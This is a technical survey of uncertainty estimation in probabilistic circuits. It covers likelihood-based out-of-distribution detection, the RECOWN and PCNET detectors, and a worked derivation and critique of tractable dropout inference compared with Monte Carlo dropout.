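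Circuits do have a practical advantage for this kind of work, since they can compute the likelihood of any subset of features. *Outlier Explanation via Sum-Product Networks* (2022) is about finding the features in which an outlier is unusual. It also describes a common practice that differs from the experiments above. In this practice, the training data may contain outliers, and practitioners assume that these are too rare for the model to give them much probability.

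### Foreign images with higher likelihoods

These results may not hold on harder data. In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on house numbers from SVHN. Glow gave the house numbers much higher likelihoods than the photographs, although the researchers had expected lower ones. The same happened when they trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST digits.

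The figures below are negative log-likelihoods in bits per pixel value, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Familiar test images | Foreign test images | Foreign images under a Glow trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 1.262 |

The gap in the top row is 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 values, or about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that rejects low-likelihood inputs would therefore reject CIFAR-10 photographs more often than SVHN house numbers. The whole SVHN histogram is shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few odd images cannot explain the gap.

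The last column helps explain these results. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 needs only about 0.33 more bits per value for house numbers than a flow trained on house numbers does. House numbers are apparently easy for either model to predict, while CIFAR-10 photographs are hard even for the model trained on them. Likelihood therefore partly reflects how easy an image is to predict, whether or not the model was trained on similar images.

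Nalisnick and colleagues investigated whether the design of Glow caused the reversal. A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a density term for a hidden vector and a volume term, which measures how much the flow stretches the space around the input. The reversal remained when they trained a flow whose volume term was the same for every input, even though the volume term had seemed to cause the high values for SVHN. For such flows, they could explain the reversal by the location and variance of the two datasets together with the curvature of the model's log-density. They also found the reversal in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and in variational autoencoders. It was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have avoided it.

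Glow and PixelCNN both compute likelihoods exactly. Exactness, the property that made circuits look promising, did not protect either of them.

None of these models is a circuit, however, and a circuit might behave differently. The RAT-SPN and random-forest experiments do not settle the question, because neither used the dataset combinations that produced the reversal. Both used models trained on MNIST, whose images are very simple, and tested on SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues found the reversal when they trained on varied images and tested on simpler ones. When they trained a Glow on SVHN instead, it did not give CIFAR-10 higher likelihoods. Ventola and colleagues also trained on SVHN and tested on photographs of objects and scenes, so their experiments don't test for the reversal either.

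The obvious test is to train a circuit on CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST and check whether it assigns higher likelihoods to SVHN or MNIST, respectively, than to the dataset it was trained on. Peharz and colleagues trained a circuit on Fashion-MNIST in 2018, but they published a comparison with images from other datasets only for their MNIST circuit. A product of Gaussians can assign a high likelihood to a featureless image, so a circuit's structure does not rule out such a reversal. This doesn't show that a trained circuit would produce one between two real datasets.

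### A circuit that checks forecasts

Some later systems use a circuit's likelihood to warn when another model's output may be unreliable. *RECOWNs* (Thoma, Yu and colleagues, 2021) attaches a circuit to a recurrent neural network that forecasts time series. The network converts the recent part of the series into frequencies and predicts the frequencies of the next part. The circuit then computes the likelihood of this forecast given the past. Fabrizio Ventola, a co-author of *RECOWNs*, later led the 2023 study of overconfident circuits.

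One experiment tested likelihood scores on forecasts of European electricity consumption, each covering a day and a half and based on two weeks of data. The 5% of forecasts with the lowest likelihood included 75% of the 5% with the largest errors, while a random choice would include about 5% of them. The lowest 10% included 98.5% of those same forecasts. Likelihood can therefore help someone who has time to check only a few forecasts decide which ones to check.

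To follow uncertainty over the course of a forecast, Thoma and colleagues defined a log-likelihood ratio score. Leaving out a weighting that assigns the likelihood to points in time, it is

score = √[(ℓ_max − ℓ) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)].

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of the forecast, and ℓ_max and ℓ_min are the highest and lowest values in the training data. If these are −100 and −500, a forecast with ℓ = −200 scores √(100/400) = 0.5. A score above one means that the forecast is less likely than anything in training. The evidence for this score is limited. Thoma and colleagues plotted a 40-day electricity forecast by a model trained to predict five days, along with a similar stretch for retail sales. The score rose as the forecasts became less accurate, but they reported no error rates for the score.

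For two reasons, RECOWN is not evidence that circuits detect distribution shift. First, its training loss gives much more weight to forecasts with small errors, so the errors that the likelihood is meant to predict also shape its training. Second, the circuit models only p(forecast | past) and not the likelihood of the past itself, so it can still assign a high likelihood to a forecast made from an unfamiliar past. The electricity test could not reveal this problem because its training and test data came from the same source.

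Thoma and colleagues also replaced the circuit with a normalizing flow, which worked about as well when the models were large. They measured how much likelihood and forecast error disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. On electricity data, the small circuit scored 0.019 and the small flow 0.045, while both large models scored 0.011. On retail sales, the large flow did slightly better than the large circuit.

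### A circuit that flags hallucinations

*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti et al., 2026) uses a circuit to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model. Its detector, PCNET, takes as input the model's activations at the last token, just before the model turns them into a prediction for the next word. A small neural network compresses these activations, which can be 4,096 numbers, to a vector z of 128 numbers, and a circuit gives z a score C(z). A low score is supposed to mean that the statement is false.

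The training data are 250 activations from true answers and 250 from false ones. The loss is

0.8 × average of −log C(z⁺) + 0.2 × average of max(0, 5 + log C(z⁻) − log C(z⁺)),

where z⁺ comes from a true answer and z⁻ from a false one. The first part raises the scores of true answers. The second part penalises the detector whenever a true answer's log-score is less than 5 nats above that of a false answer.

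Nielsen and colleagues tested four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. Here are the lowest and highest AUROCs across the four models, with two of the baselines. HaloScope learns from a model's internal activations on unlabelled text, and token likelihood uses only the probabilities of the output words.

| Dataset | PCNET | HaloScope | Token likelihood |
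|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.95–0.98 | 0.63–0.97 | 0.55–0.56 |
| SQuAD v2.0 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.82–0.97 | 0.61–0.62 |
| TriviaQA | 0.91–0.98 | 0.72–0.95 | 0.76–0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.66–0.81 | 0.53–0.61 | 0.47–0.53 |

PCNET is closer to a trained classifier than to the density estimator for finding anomalies that Nielsen and colleagues describe. It trains on examples of hallucinations, whereas an OOD detector normally trains only on familiar data. The compression network is also trained jointly with the circuit. If it mapped every activation, true or false, to one point of high density, the first part of the loss would be very low. The second part, which needs labelled hallucinations, counteracts this. C(z) is not a proper density, because each leaf multiplies its log-likelihood by a trainable factor between 0 and 1 and nothing renormalises the result.

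Nielsen and colleagues describe no baseline that trains a simple classifier on the same 500 labelled activations, so the labels may account for much of PCNET's lead. On the largest model, HaloScope comes within 0.02 of PCNET on every dataset except TruthfulQA.

The false answers may also be too easy to detect. In the published examples, a question about Henry VIII's second wife is answered "PARIS", and one about an English county is answered "ROBERT SCHUMANN". These look like answers to other questions, not mistakes that a language model would make. Another baseline, which judges the text of the answers, has nearly the same AUROC for all four language models, which also suggests that all four were given the same answers. If so, the results may not carry over to real hallucinations. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained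 detectors on internal activations and found that they generalised poorly from hallucinations written in by hand to ones that a model had produced. PCNET also does worst on TruthfulQA, whose false answers are common misconceptions.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee few false alarms in use, either. Nielsen and colleagues used PCNET to decide when to correct the language model, and set the intervention threshold well below the one that best separated true from false answers. With the smallest language model, PCNET intervened on about 78% of prompts, although only half of the answers in the evaluation were false. If both figures refer to the same prompts, it intervened on at least 56% of the correct answers.

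### Unfamiliar inputs with confident labels

The success of the likelihood experiments is consistent with the finding that circuit classifiers are overconfident, because the experiments measured different quantities. Peharz and colleagues measured p(x) on a circuit trained on MNIST, while Ventola and colleagues measured the entropy of p(y | x) on circuits trained on house numbers, among other data. An image can have a very low p(x) and still get a nearly certain label, like the photograph of a sofa in the earlier calculation.

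Correia and colleagues prove that a decision tree converted into a probabilistic circuit keeps exactly the same class probabilities if the features and the class are independent within each leaf. Adding a density p(x) therefore cannot make the tree's predictions any less confident.

In their illustration, all 20 training examples with X2 above 0.5 belong to one class, so the tree gives that class a probability of one whenever X2 exceeds 0.5. Suppose the density fitted to these examples is a Gaussian in X2 with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.05, cut off at 0.5. Moving an input from X2 = 0.6 to X2 = 0.9 lowers its likelihood by a factor of e^18, or about 66 million. The class probability stays at one and the predictive entropy at zero, so the input would easily trigger an alarm based on likelihood but never one based on entropy.

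Entropy is sometimes more informative. The random forest reached an AUROC of 0.943 using entropy alone, on the same images for which the circuit's likelihood reached 0.992. A forest averages many trees, which often disagree about a foreign image even when each tree is certain.

Likelihood is also the wrong tool for catching some errors. Peharz and colleagues found digits that their circuit had misclassified among the most likely 5% of the MNIST digits. Two were 2s that looked like 7s, and another could have been a 6 or a 0. These digits look ordinary but have ambiguous labels, so a check that flags only low-likelihood inputs would miss all of them.

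## Computing dropout uncertainty in a circuit without sampling

A circuit computes its likelihoods and class probabilities from one fixed set of weights, so they don't measure how much the output would change if those weights were slightly different. Monte Carlo dropout estimates this roughly by running the model many times, each time with random parts removed, and measuring how much the outputs vary. Researchers first used it with neural networks, where each input needs many runs. In a circuit, formulas can replace nearly all of this sampling. The exception is the last step, where Bayes' rule divides one likelihood by the sum of all of them. The formula for that step is only approximate and can be badly wrong.

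### Monte Carlo dropout in neural networks

Dropout was introduced to prevent overfitting. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019) describes the original 2012 version, in which each neuron has a 0.5 probability of being left out at each training step. After training, all neurons are used, with their outputs scaled down to compensate.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, kept the random removals switched on after training. For an input x they run the network T times, with fresh removals each time, and get the outputs y_1, …, y_T. The prediction is the average of these outputs, and its variance is

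Var ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ y_t² − [(1/T) Σ y_t]².

The last two terms together give the variance of the T outputs. The term 1/τ represents noise in the data. It is the same for every input and depends on the dropout rate, the weight decay strength, the number of training examples and an assumed length-scale.

Gal and Ghahramani justified the method by proving that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process. The method needs no change to the network, so it works on any existing network trained with dropout. However, a hundred runs take a hundred times the computation of one, even in parallel, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many runs.

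Several researchers tried to avoid sampling. Labach and colleagues describe fast dropout, a 2013 method that approximates a layer's outputs under dropout with a Gaussian distribution. Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, borrowed error propagation from physics. They treat the effect of dropout as measurement error and track the covariance matrix Σ of the activations from layer to layer. A linear layer with weight matrix W transforms Σ into exactly WΣWᵀ. At a non-linear step, they approximate the function by its tangent at the mean.

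On nine small regression datasets, the formula from Postels and colleagues took 0.06 seconds, compared with 3 to 5 seconds for 10,000 random runs. It fitted the test data about equally well on most of the datasets. Images are harder because a layer with N units has N² covariances to store. For convolutional networks, they therefore kept only the N variances and treated the units as uncorrelated.

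They tested this shortcut on Bayesian SegNet, a network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image. In the variant with dropout deep inside the network, the formula gave variances that were far too small. The average gap between the formula and sampling was 93.7% of the average sampled variance. Both methods still marked similar regions of the images as uncertain, and the share of mislabelled pixels rose with the uncertainty in much the same way. Ignoring the covariances mostly changed the scale of the uncertainty, not the ranking of the pixels. The same shortcut can be used in circuits.

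### Removing an edge under a sum node

Ventola and colleagues apply dropout to the edges below sum nodes. Product nodes have no weights, and they leave those unchanged. Each edge below a sum node gets its own random switch δ, which is 1 with probability q and 0 with the dropout probability p = 1 − q:

S = Σ δ_i w_i N_i.

Here N_i is the value of the i-th child and w_i is its weight. The experiments used p = 0.1 for circuits trained on SVHN and p = 0.2 for those trained on MNIST.

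An edge below a sum node has a clear meaning, unlike most neurons in a network, because a sum node is a mixture. According to appliedAI's *Sum-Product Networks*, setting a child's value to zero simulates the absence of one mixture component. If the second edge of the example circuit drops out, only the first product remains. Peharz and colleagues had already used this kind of dropout to limit overfitting when they trained RAT-SPNs. They also dropped inputs by setting leaves to one, the usual way to sum out a variable.

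The switches are on edges, not nodes, so a node can drop out for one parent and stay for another. The closest neural network method is dropconnect, which Labach and colleagues describe as a generalisation of dropout that removes individual weights.

Removing an edge leaves the other weights unchanged. Without its second edge, the example circuit's weights add up to 0.6, and its values over the four possible inputs also add up to 0.6. A circuit with missing edges therefore no longer defines a probability distribution. Removing an edge can lower the value at the root but never raise it.

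Ventola, Braun and colleagues report in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know (Supplementary Material)* that their SVHN circuit has 1.83 million parameters. About 614,000 of these belong to Gaussian leaves, so some 1.22 million are weights on edges below sum nodes. Dropout can remove any subset of these edges, which gives about 2^1,220,000 possible patterns. Monte Carlo dropout with 100 runs samples 100 of them, while tractable dropout inference (TDI) aims to compute the mean and variance over all of them in one pass.

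### Means and variances, node by node

TDI works from the leaves upwards, like an ordinary evaluation, but computes a mean and a variance for each node instead of a single value. A leaf has no switches below it, so its mean is its ordinary value and its variance is zero.

At a sum node, the switch on an edge is independent of everything below that edge. The mean of δ_i N_i is therefore q E[N_i], and

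E[S] = q Σ w_i E[N_i].

For the variance of a single term, note that δ² = δ, because δ is either 0 or 1. Then

Var[δN] = E[δ²N²] − (E[δN])²
= q E[N²] − q² E[N]²
= q (Var[N] + E[N]²) − q² E[N]²
= q (Var[N] + p E[N]²).

Two different edges have independent switches, so the covariance of δ_i N_i and δ_j N_j is q² Cov[N_i, N_j]. Adding everything up gives

Var[S] = q Σ w_i² (Var[N_i] + p E[N_i]²) + q² Σ w_i w_j Cov[N_i, N_j],

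where the last sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. The part with p E[N_i]² is new variance from the sum node's own switches, and Var[N_i] is variance from switches further down. The last sum accounts for children that rise and fall together.

For product nodes, decomposability does the work. The children of a product cover different variables, so they have no nodes in common and no switches in common, which makes them independent. Hence

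E[P] = ∏ E[N_i],
Var[P] = ∏ (Var[N_i] + E[N_i]²) − ∏ E[N_i]².

The second line is just E[P²] − E[P]², with E[P²] written as a product because the children are independent.

Covariances also need a rule. For two different sum nodes S and S′, with children N_i and N′_j, it is

Cov[S, S′] = q² Σ_i Σ_j w_i w′_j Cov[N_i, N′_j].

If the two nodes share a child, the covariance of that child with itself is its variance.

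Likelihoods of images are often too small to store as ordinary numbers, so RAT-SPN software works with logarithms, as appliedAI notes. Variances are even smaller. Storing the log of the mean and the relative variance, v = Var/E², avoids this problem. The product rule then becomes 1 + v_P = ∏ (1 + v_i).

The means add very little, because dropout scales the mean likelihood of every input by the same factor. In a RAT-SPN of depth 5, choosing one child at every sum node on the way down passes through 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 sum nodes, whichever children one chooses. Each sum node contributes a factor q = 1 − p, so with p = 0.1 the mean likelihood of an input is its ordinary likelihood times 0.9^31 ≈ 0.038. Ranking inputs by mean likelihood therefore gives the same order as before, and any new information must come from the variance.

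### The example circuit at (1,1)

For the input (1,1) the two products of the example circuit have the values 0.72 and 0.06, and the root has weights 0.6 and 0.4. With p = 0.1 the mean is 0.9 × 0.456 = 0.4104. Only leaves lie below the products, so the products have no variance or covariance, and the variance at the root is

0.9 × 0.1 × (0.6² × 0.72² + 0.4² × 0.06²) = 0.09 × 0.1872 = 0.016848.

Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.130. With two edges one can also simply list every pattern:

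| Edges that remain | Probability | Root value |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 0.456 |
| Only the first | 0.09 | 0.432 |
| Only the second | 0.09 | 0.024 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0 |

The weighted average of the root values is 0.36936 + 0.03888 + 0.00216 = 0.4104. The average of their squares is 0.185276, and subtracting 0.4104² leaves 0.016848. Both results match the formulas.

Nearly all the variance comes from patterns that lack the first edge, which occur 10% of the time. A hundred random runs would contain about ten such patterns, give or take three. The standard deviation estimated from those runs would therefore typically be off by about 13%, while the formula has no sampling error.

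Ventola and colleagues also let users set a leaf's variance above zero if they have prior knowledge of its uncertainty. Suppose the leaf with the value 0.9 in the first product has a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance of that product is then (0.0025 + 0.81) × 0.64 − 0.5184 = 0.0016, and the standard deviation at the root rises from 0.130 to 0.132. Ventola and colleagues consider this impossible in Monte Carlo dropout and count it as an advantage of their method. But a sampling run could draw random leaf values as easily as random switches, so the advantage is mainly convenience.

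### When branches share nodes

The example circuit is a tree, in which no node has more than one parent. Larger circuits usually share nodes between branches to save space, and a switch inside a shared node affects several branches.

A nearly minimal example has a root with two product children, each with weight 0.5. Each product multiplies the same sum node over X1 by its own leaf over X2. The shared sum node has a single edge, to a leaf with the value 0.8, and both X2 leaves have the value 0.5. With p = 0.1, the shared node has a variance of 0.09 × 0.8² = 0.0576, so each product has a variance of 0.25 × 0.0576 = 0.0144. The two products are always equal, so their covariance is also 0.0144.

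At the root, the terms without covariance add up to 0.012312 and the covariance term adds 0.005832, so the true variance is 0.018144 and the standard deviation is 0.135. Leaving out the covariance would give a standard deviation of 0.111.

The covariance was obvious here, but it is difficult to compute in general because it requires the mean of P × P′ for two product nodes P and P′. Suppose P splits the variables into X1 and {X2, X3}, while P′ splits them into {X1, X2} and X3. The child of P′ over {X1, X2} can share nodes with both children of P, so the mean of P × P′ does not separate into independent factors. Incompatible splits also prevent efficient multiplication of circuits, which is a closely related problem because a variance is an average of squares. Ventola and colleagues have no closed form for arbitrary graphs, but they propose three workarounds.

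**Known structure.** In a tree the covariances are all zero, because nothing is shared. This covers a good many circuits, since the common algorithms that learn a circuit's structure from data, such as LearnSPN, produce trees. In a RAT-SPN, the products at any one split all divide the variables in the same way. Let L and R be the left and right child of one product, and L′ and R′ those of another. The left side is independent of the right side, so

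Cov[P, P′] = Cov[L, L′] E[R] E[R′] + Cov[R, R′] E[L] E[L′] + Cov[L, L′] Cov[R, R′].

Each covariance on the right is between two sum nodes one level lower, so one can compute them all from the bottom up. Products from different repetitions of the random splitting procedure have zero covariance because the repetitions have separate nodes.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the covariance of two nodes lies between −√(Var[N] Var[N′]) and +√(Var[N] Var[N′]). In the small example, this puts the standard deviation at the root between 0.080 and 0.135. If the leaves are fixed, zero is a tighter lower limit on the covariance, though Ventola and colleagues don't mention it. Restoring an edge then never lowers any node's value, and quantities that all increase with the same independent switches cannot have a negative covariance (the Harris inequality). This narrows the range of the standard deviation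 to between 0.111 and 0.135.

If each parent had its own copy of a shared node, with its own switches, the circuit would become a tree that represents the same distribution. Ignoring the covariance terms has the same effect as making these copies, so they don't need to be built. The result is exact for the tree and is the lower limit just described for the real circuit.

| Method | Works for | Result for the likelihood variance | Cost |
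|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Trees | Exact | Linear |
| Shared split | RAT-SPNs | Exact | Quadratic in the children of a sum node |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | Any circuit | A range | Linear |
| Copies | Any circuit | Exact for the tree of copies, otherwise too low | Linear |

In the SVHN circuit, a typical sum node has 20 × 20 = 400 children, which form 79,800 pairs, so computation that grows quadratically with the number of children is slow. The bounds can be computed without listing the pairs. If s_i is the standard deviation of child i, the sum of w_i w_j s_i s_j over all pairs with i ≠ j equals (Σ w_i s_i)² − Σ w_i² s_i², which takes one pass over the children.

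Unlike the networks that Postels and colleagues studied, a circuit needs no tangent approximation at any step up to the root, because its sums are linear and its products combine independent values. The means are exact in any smooth and decomposable circuit, and so are the variances if the covariances are known.

### From likelihoods to class probabilities

A classifier needs one more step, which is to compute the class probability U / Z, where U = p(x | y) p(y) for a given class and Z is the sum of these values over all classes. Dropout makes both U and Z random, so the mean of U / Z can't be computed by just dividing the mean of U by the mean of Z.

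The standard remedy is a Taylor approximation. Write U = E[U] (1 + a) and Z = E[Z] (1 + b), where a and b are relative deviations with mean zero, and let r = E[U] / E[Z]. For small b, 1 / (1 + b) is approximately 1 − b + b², so

U / Z ≈ r (1 + a − b − ab + b²).

Taking the mean of this expression, and the variance of its first-order part, gives the formulas that Ventola and colleagues use:

E[U/Z] ≈ r (1 − Cov[U, Z] / (E[U] E[Z]) + Var[Z] / E[Z]²),
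Var[U/Z] ≈ r² (Var[U] / E[U]² − 2 Cov[U, Z] / (E[U] E[Z]) + Var[Z] / E[Z]²).

The covariance terms in these formulas allow for dependence between U and Z, although Ventola and colleagues write that the formulas imply independence, which cannot hold because Z includes U. The formulas' weak point is the assumption that b is small. If dropout removes almost all of Z, b is close to −1, and the approximation 1 − b + b² stays below 3, while the true value, 1 / (1 + b), can be far larger.

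The size of the deviations depends on how evenly the edges contribute. In the SVHN circuit with p = 0.1, the standard deviation of a class likelihood is about 1% of its mean if all edges contribute equally. If a single child dominates at every sum node, the likelihood falls to nearly zero unless dropout keeps all 31 dominant edges, and the chance of keeping them all is 3.8%. The standard deviation is then about five times the mean. Images may be closer to the second case, because one child can easily fit an image far better than its siblings.

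### A test with two leaves

The ratio formulas can be checked on a case small enough to solve by hand, though Ventola and colleagues do not do this. In one such case, there are two classes, A and B, with equal priors, each class root has a single edge to its own leaf, and p = 0.1. The leaf of class A has a far higher likelihood than the leaf of class B, so the circuit without dropout gives A a probability of almost one.

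Again there are only four patterns:

- Both edges remain, with probability 0.81. Class A gets a probability of one.
- Only A's edge remains, with probability 0.09. Class A again gets one.
- Only B's edge remains, with probability 0.09. Class A gets zero.
- Neither edge remains, with probability 0.01. The class probability is zero divided by zero, so this pattern has to be left out.

The mean probability of A is therefore 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91, and its standard deviation is about 0.29. The predictive entropy calculated from this mean is 0.44 bits.

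Each root's variance divided by its squared mean is p/q, or about 0.111. Class B contributes almost nothing to Z, so U and Z are practically equal, as are Var[U], Var[Z] and Cov[U, Z]. In the formula for the mean, the two corrections cancel, so the result is one. In the formula for the variance, the three terms add up to zero. The approximation therefore returns complete certainty for an input whose class changes in about one run out of eleven.

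The result is worse if one ignores the covariance between U and Z. The mean is then 1 + 0.111, which is impossible for a probability. Here are the results for less extreme inputs as well, each as a mean and a standard deviation:

| Probability of A without dropout | All patterns listed | Formula with covariance | Formula with Cov[U, Z] = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.21 | 0.50 and 0.12 | 0.53 and 0.20 |
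| 0.9 | 0.83 and 0.26 | 0.89 and 0.04 | 0.98 and 0.40 |
| Practically 1 | 0.91 and 0.29 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 1.11 and 0.47 |

The formula with covariance becomes less accurate as the circuit becomes more confident. For these two leaves, it gives a standard deviation of 0.47 × r (1 − r), which depends only on the circuit's original class probability r and approaches zero as r approaches one. The formula therefore adds no information about overconfident predictions, which are the ones TDI should expose.

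A Taylor approximation can miss dropout uncertainty when one class is much more likely than the others, because it uses only the slope and curvature at the mean. Halving that class's likelihood barely changes its probability, so both slope and curvature are close to zero. The probability changes substantially only if the class loses nearly all its likelihood, which happens when its edge drops out. Adding more terms to the series would not help.

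A class root in the SVHN circuit has 2,000 edges instead of one, so in practice dropout never reduces its likelihood to exactly zero. But if one child fits dozens of nats better than all the others, dropping the edge to that child has nearly the same effect, and each class has its own edge to that child. The two-leaf case is therefore a fair model of a RAT-SPN in which one child dominates at the root.

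### How far the ratio formula can move a confident prediction

The two leaves may be unusual, but there is also a limit that holds for the whole SVHN circuit. The ratio of the means, r, equals the ordinary class probability because the factor 0.9^31 appears in both U and Z and cancels. Any change to the class probabilities must therefore come from the correction terms. These depend on relative variances and covariances, none of which can exceed 1 / 0.9^31 − 1, or about 25, in this circuit.

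If the ordinary circuit gives its most probable class a probability of 1 − ε, the corrections are proportional to ε, the total probability of the other classes. With the covariances included, the formula lowers the mean by at most about 25ε and gives a standard deviation of at most about 7ε. For an ordinary probability of 0.99999, the mean therefore cannot fall below about 0.9997. At p = 0.2, the value for MNIST, the mean can fall by up to about 1,000ε, but for the same prediction it would still be at least about 0.99.

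Setting Cov[U, Z] to zero doesn't raise the entropy either. Every class mean is then too high by the same factor, 1 + Var[Z] / E[Z]², and rescaling the means to add up to one cancels this factor and returns the ordinary class probabilities. The standard deviation, however, becomes large for confident predictions, as the table shows, so the uncertainty estimate for the same image can be zero or large depending on how one treats this covariance.

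Ventola and colleagues plot the square root of the variance formula above as their measure of uncertainty, but they do not specify how they obtained the covariances. The pseudocode in their supplement computes a covariance for every pair of children, but in their list of limitations they leave the propagation of covariance in arbitrary structures to future work. They have released their code, which should show which version the experiments used.

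The supplement also derives a longer approximation, which expands the class probability in all the class likelihoods at once. In the printed version, the second-order term lacks its factor of one half, one mixed derivative has the wrong sign, and one coefficient in the variance should be squared. The approximation also adds the same correction to the mean of every class, so the class probabilities no longer add up to one. Fixing these errors would not help with the two leaves, because the slope and curvature there are close to zero.

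In the reported benchmark results, TDI raises the predictive entropy of unfamiliar images considerably. The ratio formula cannot produce such a rise from class probabilities that were already close to one, so either the ordinary probabilities on those images were less extreme or the circuits differed in some other way, possibly in their training. Ventola and colleagues write that TDI leaves training unchanged, but they also describe the dropout probability as a choice to consider for both training and inference. If they trained the TDI circuits with dropout and the ordinary ones without it, part of the improvement could come from the training rather than the formulas.

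## What dropout variance measures, compared with uncertain weights

Ventola and colleagues use dropout variance as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, but the variance depends on how evenly an input's likelihood is spread over the children of the sum nodes. Their formulas don't include the number of training examples or a measure of how well the input fits.

### A formula for dominance

Take a single sum node whose children are fixed leaves, so that the children have no variance of their own. With dropout probability p and q = 1 − p, the mean is q Σ w_i N_i and the variance is pq Σ w_i² N_i². Let r_i be the share of the total that child i contributes:

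r_i = w_i N_i / Σ w_j N_j.

Dividing the variance by the squared mean then gives

Var[S] / E[S]² = (p/q) Σ r_i².

This result follows from Ventola and colleagues' formulas, though they don't state it. The sum of squared shares, which economists call the Herfindahl index and use to measure market concentration, equals one if a single child contributes everything and 1/K if K children contribute equally. For a sum node with 400 children and p = 0.1, the relative variance therefore lies between about 0.0003 and 0.111.

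In the example circuit, the two products contribute shares of 0.947 and 0.053 at the input (1,1), so the relative variance is 0.100. At (1,0), the shares are 0.659 and 0.341, and the relative variance is 0.061. The input (1,0) has the lower relative variance even though it is less likely (0.164 against 0.456), so using relative variance to measure unfamiliarity would rank these two inputs in the wrong order.

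The formula also gives the same result when all the children's values fall by the same factor. The extra variable X3, for example, is 1 with probability 0.001 whatever the class, so the input (1,1,1) is a thousand times less likely than (1,1). The shares are the same for both inputs, and so is the relative variance. The variance before division is a million times smaller for the rare input, which would therefore look more certain on that scale.

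Larger circuits have the same property. Multiplying out all the sums and products turns the root into a long list of terms, each of which uses one edge at every sum node it passes through. Draw two of these terms at random, with probabilities equal to their shares of the mean root value, and let k be the number of edges they have in common. Then

1 + Var[S] / E[S]² = the average of q^(−k).

This holds because two terms are more likely to both survive dropout if they depend on the same edges. The result also covers circuits whose branches share nodes. In the small shared-node circuit of the previous section, two random terms have two edges in common half the time and one edge otherwise, so the average is 0.5/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 ≈ 1.173, which is 0.173 above 1. Dividing the variance computed there, 0.018144, by the squared mean also gives 0.173.

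Class probabilities under dropout depend on shares too, because Bayes' rule cancels any common factor. If every child's log-likelihood is exactly 1,000 nats lower for one image than for another, dropout gives the two images the same class probabilities with the same spread. This holds for both random sampling and the formulas.

### When dominance accompanies unfamiliar inputs

Dominance can still be a useful warning sign if unfamiliar inputs happen to produce it. Suppose a sum node mixes two Gaussians in equal parts, with means 0 and 2 and standard deviation 1. The log-ratio of their densities at x is 2x − 2, so one of them increasingly dominates as x moves away from 1. With p = 0.1, the relative variance is 0.056 at x = 1, 0.088 at x = 2 and 0.111 at x = 10. The distant input has the highest value, but the relative variance can't exceed p/q, which is about 0.111, and an ordinary input at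 x = 2 already reaches 79% of that limit.

If the second mean moves from 2 to 10, the point x = 5 lies in a gap with almost no data. Both Gaussians contribute equally there, so the relative variance falls to its minimum of 0.056. It is 0.111 at the centre of either cluster, so dropout assigns the lowest uncertainty to whichever of these points has the least data nearby.

One child of a sum node can easily fit an image dozens of nats better than its siblings, whether the image shows a house number or a sofa. Dropout variance is then near its maximum for both kinds of image and cannot separate them. It can separate them only if familiar images spread their likelihood over several children and foreign images do not. Training with dropout might produce this pattern, since it penalises a circuit that relies on a single edge for a training image but applies no such penalty for images outside the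 training set. Only experiments can establish whether it does, because the pattern would depend on the trained circuit and the data.

### Does dropout variance count as epistemic uncertainty?

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but Ian Osband argued in a 2016 workshop paper that dropout variance doesn't have to shrink. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2020) corrected and extended his derivation.

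They consider a very simple network that adds up K weights, each of which drops out with probability p, and train it to predict the average ȳ of a set of numbers. If all the weights converge to the same value, the variance of the output at the optimum is

Var = K p q ȳ² / (Kq + p)².

In this expression, the variance depends on the dropout probability, the size of the network and the square of the predicted value, but not on the number of observations or their spread. Dividing it by the squared mean output gives (p/q)/K, the dominance formula for a sum node with K equal shares. The objection therefore applies to circuits too, with the same algebra.

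Verdoja and Kyrki checked the derivation with K = 500 and two sets of 3,200 numbers, both with mean 10, whose standard deviations were 1 and 10. At p = 0.2 the theory gives a variance of 0.050 for both sets, and they measured 0.058 and 0.076. At p = 0.5 it gives 0.199, and they measured 0.214 and 0.249. The measured dropout variance was therefore less than a third larger for the second set at either p, whereas the ordinary sampling variance of an average of 3,200 numbers is about a hundred times larger (0.031, compared with 0.0003 for the first set).

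They also trained larger, non-linear networks on a noisy constant function. When the last layer had a bias term, the network learned the constant through that term and set the other weights to zero, so the dropout variance vanished. Without the bias term, the variance was constant and grew with the dropout rate. Whether dropout showed any uncertainty therefore depended on a small design choice, even though both networks had learned from the same data.

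Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related lemma that, for networks of any architecture, duplicating every training example leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They admit that the lemma is somewhat contrived, and it assumes a fixed regulariser strength. In the Bayesian reading of dropout, weight decay weakens as the number of examples grows, so duplication would change the weights. But with a fixed dropout rate, the random removals are as frequent after a million observations as after ten.

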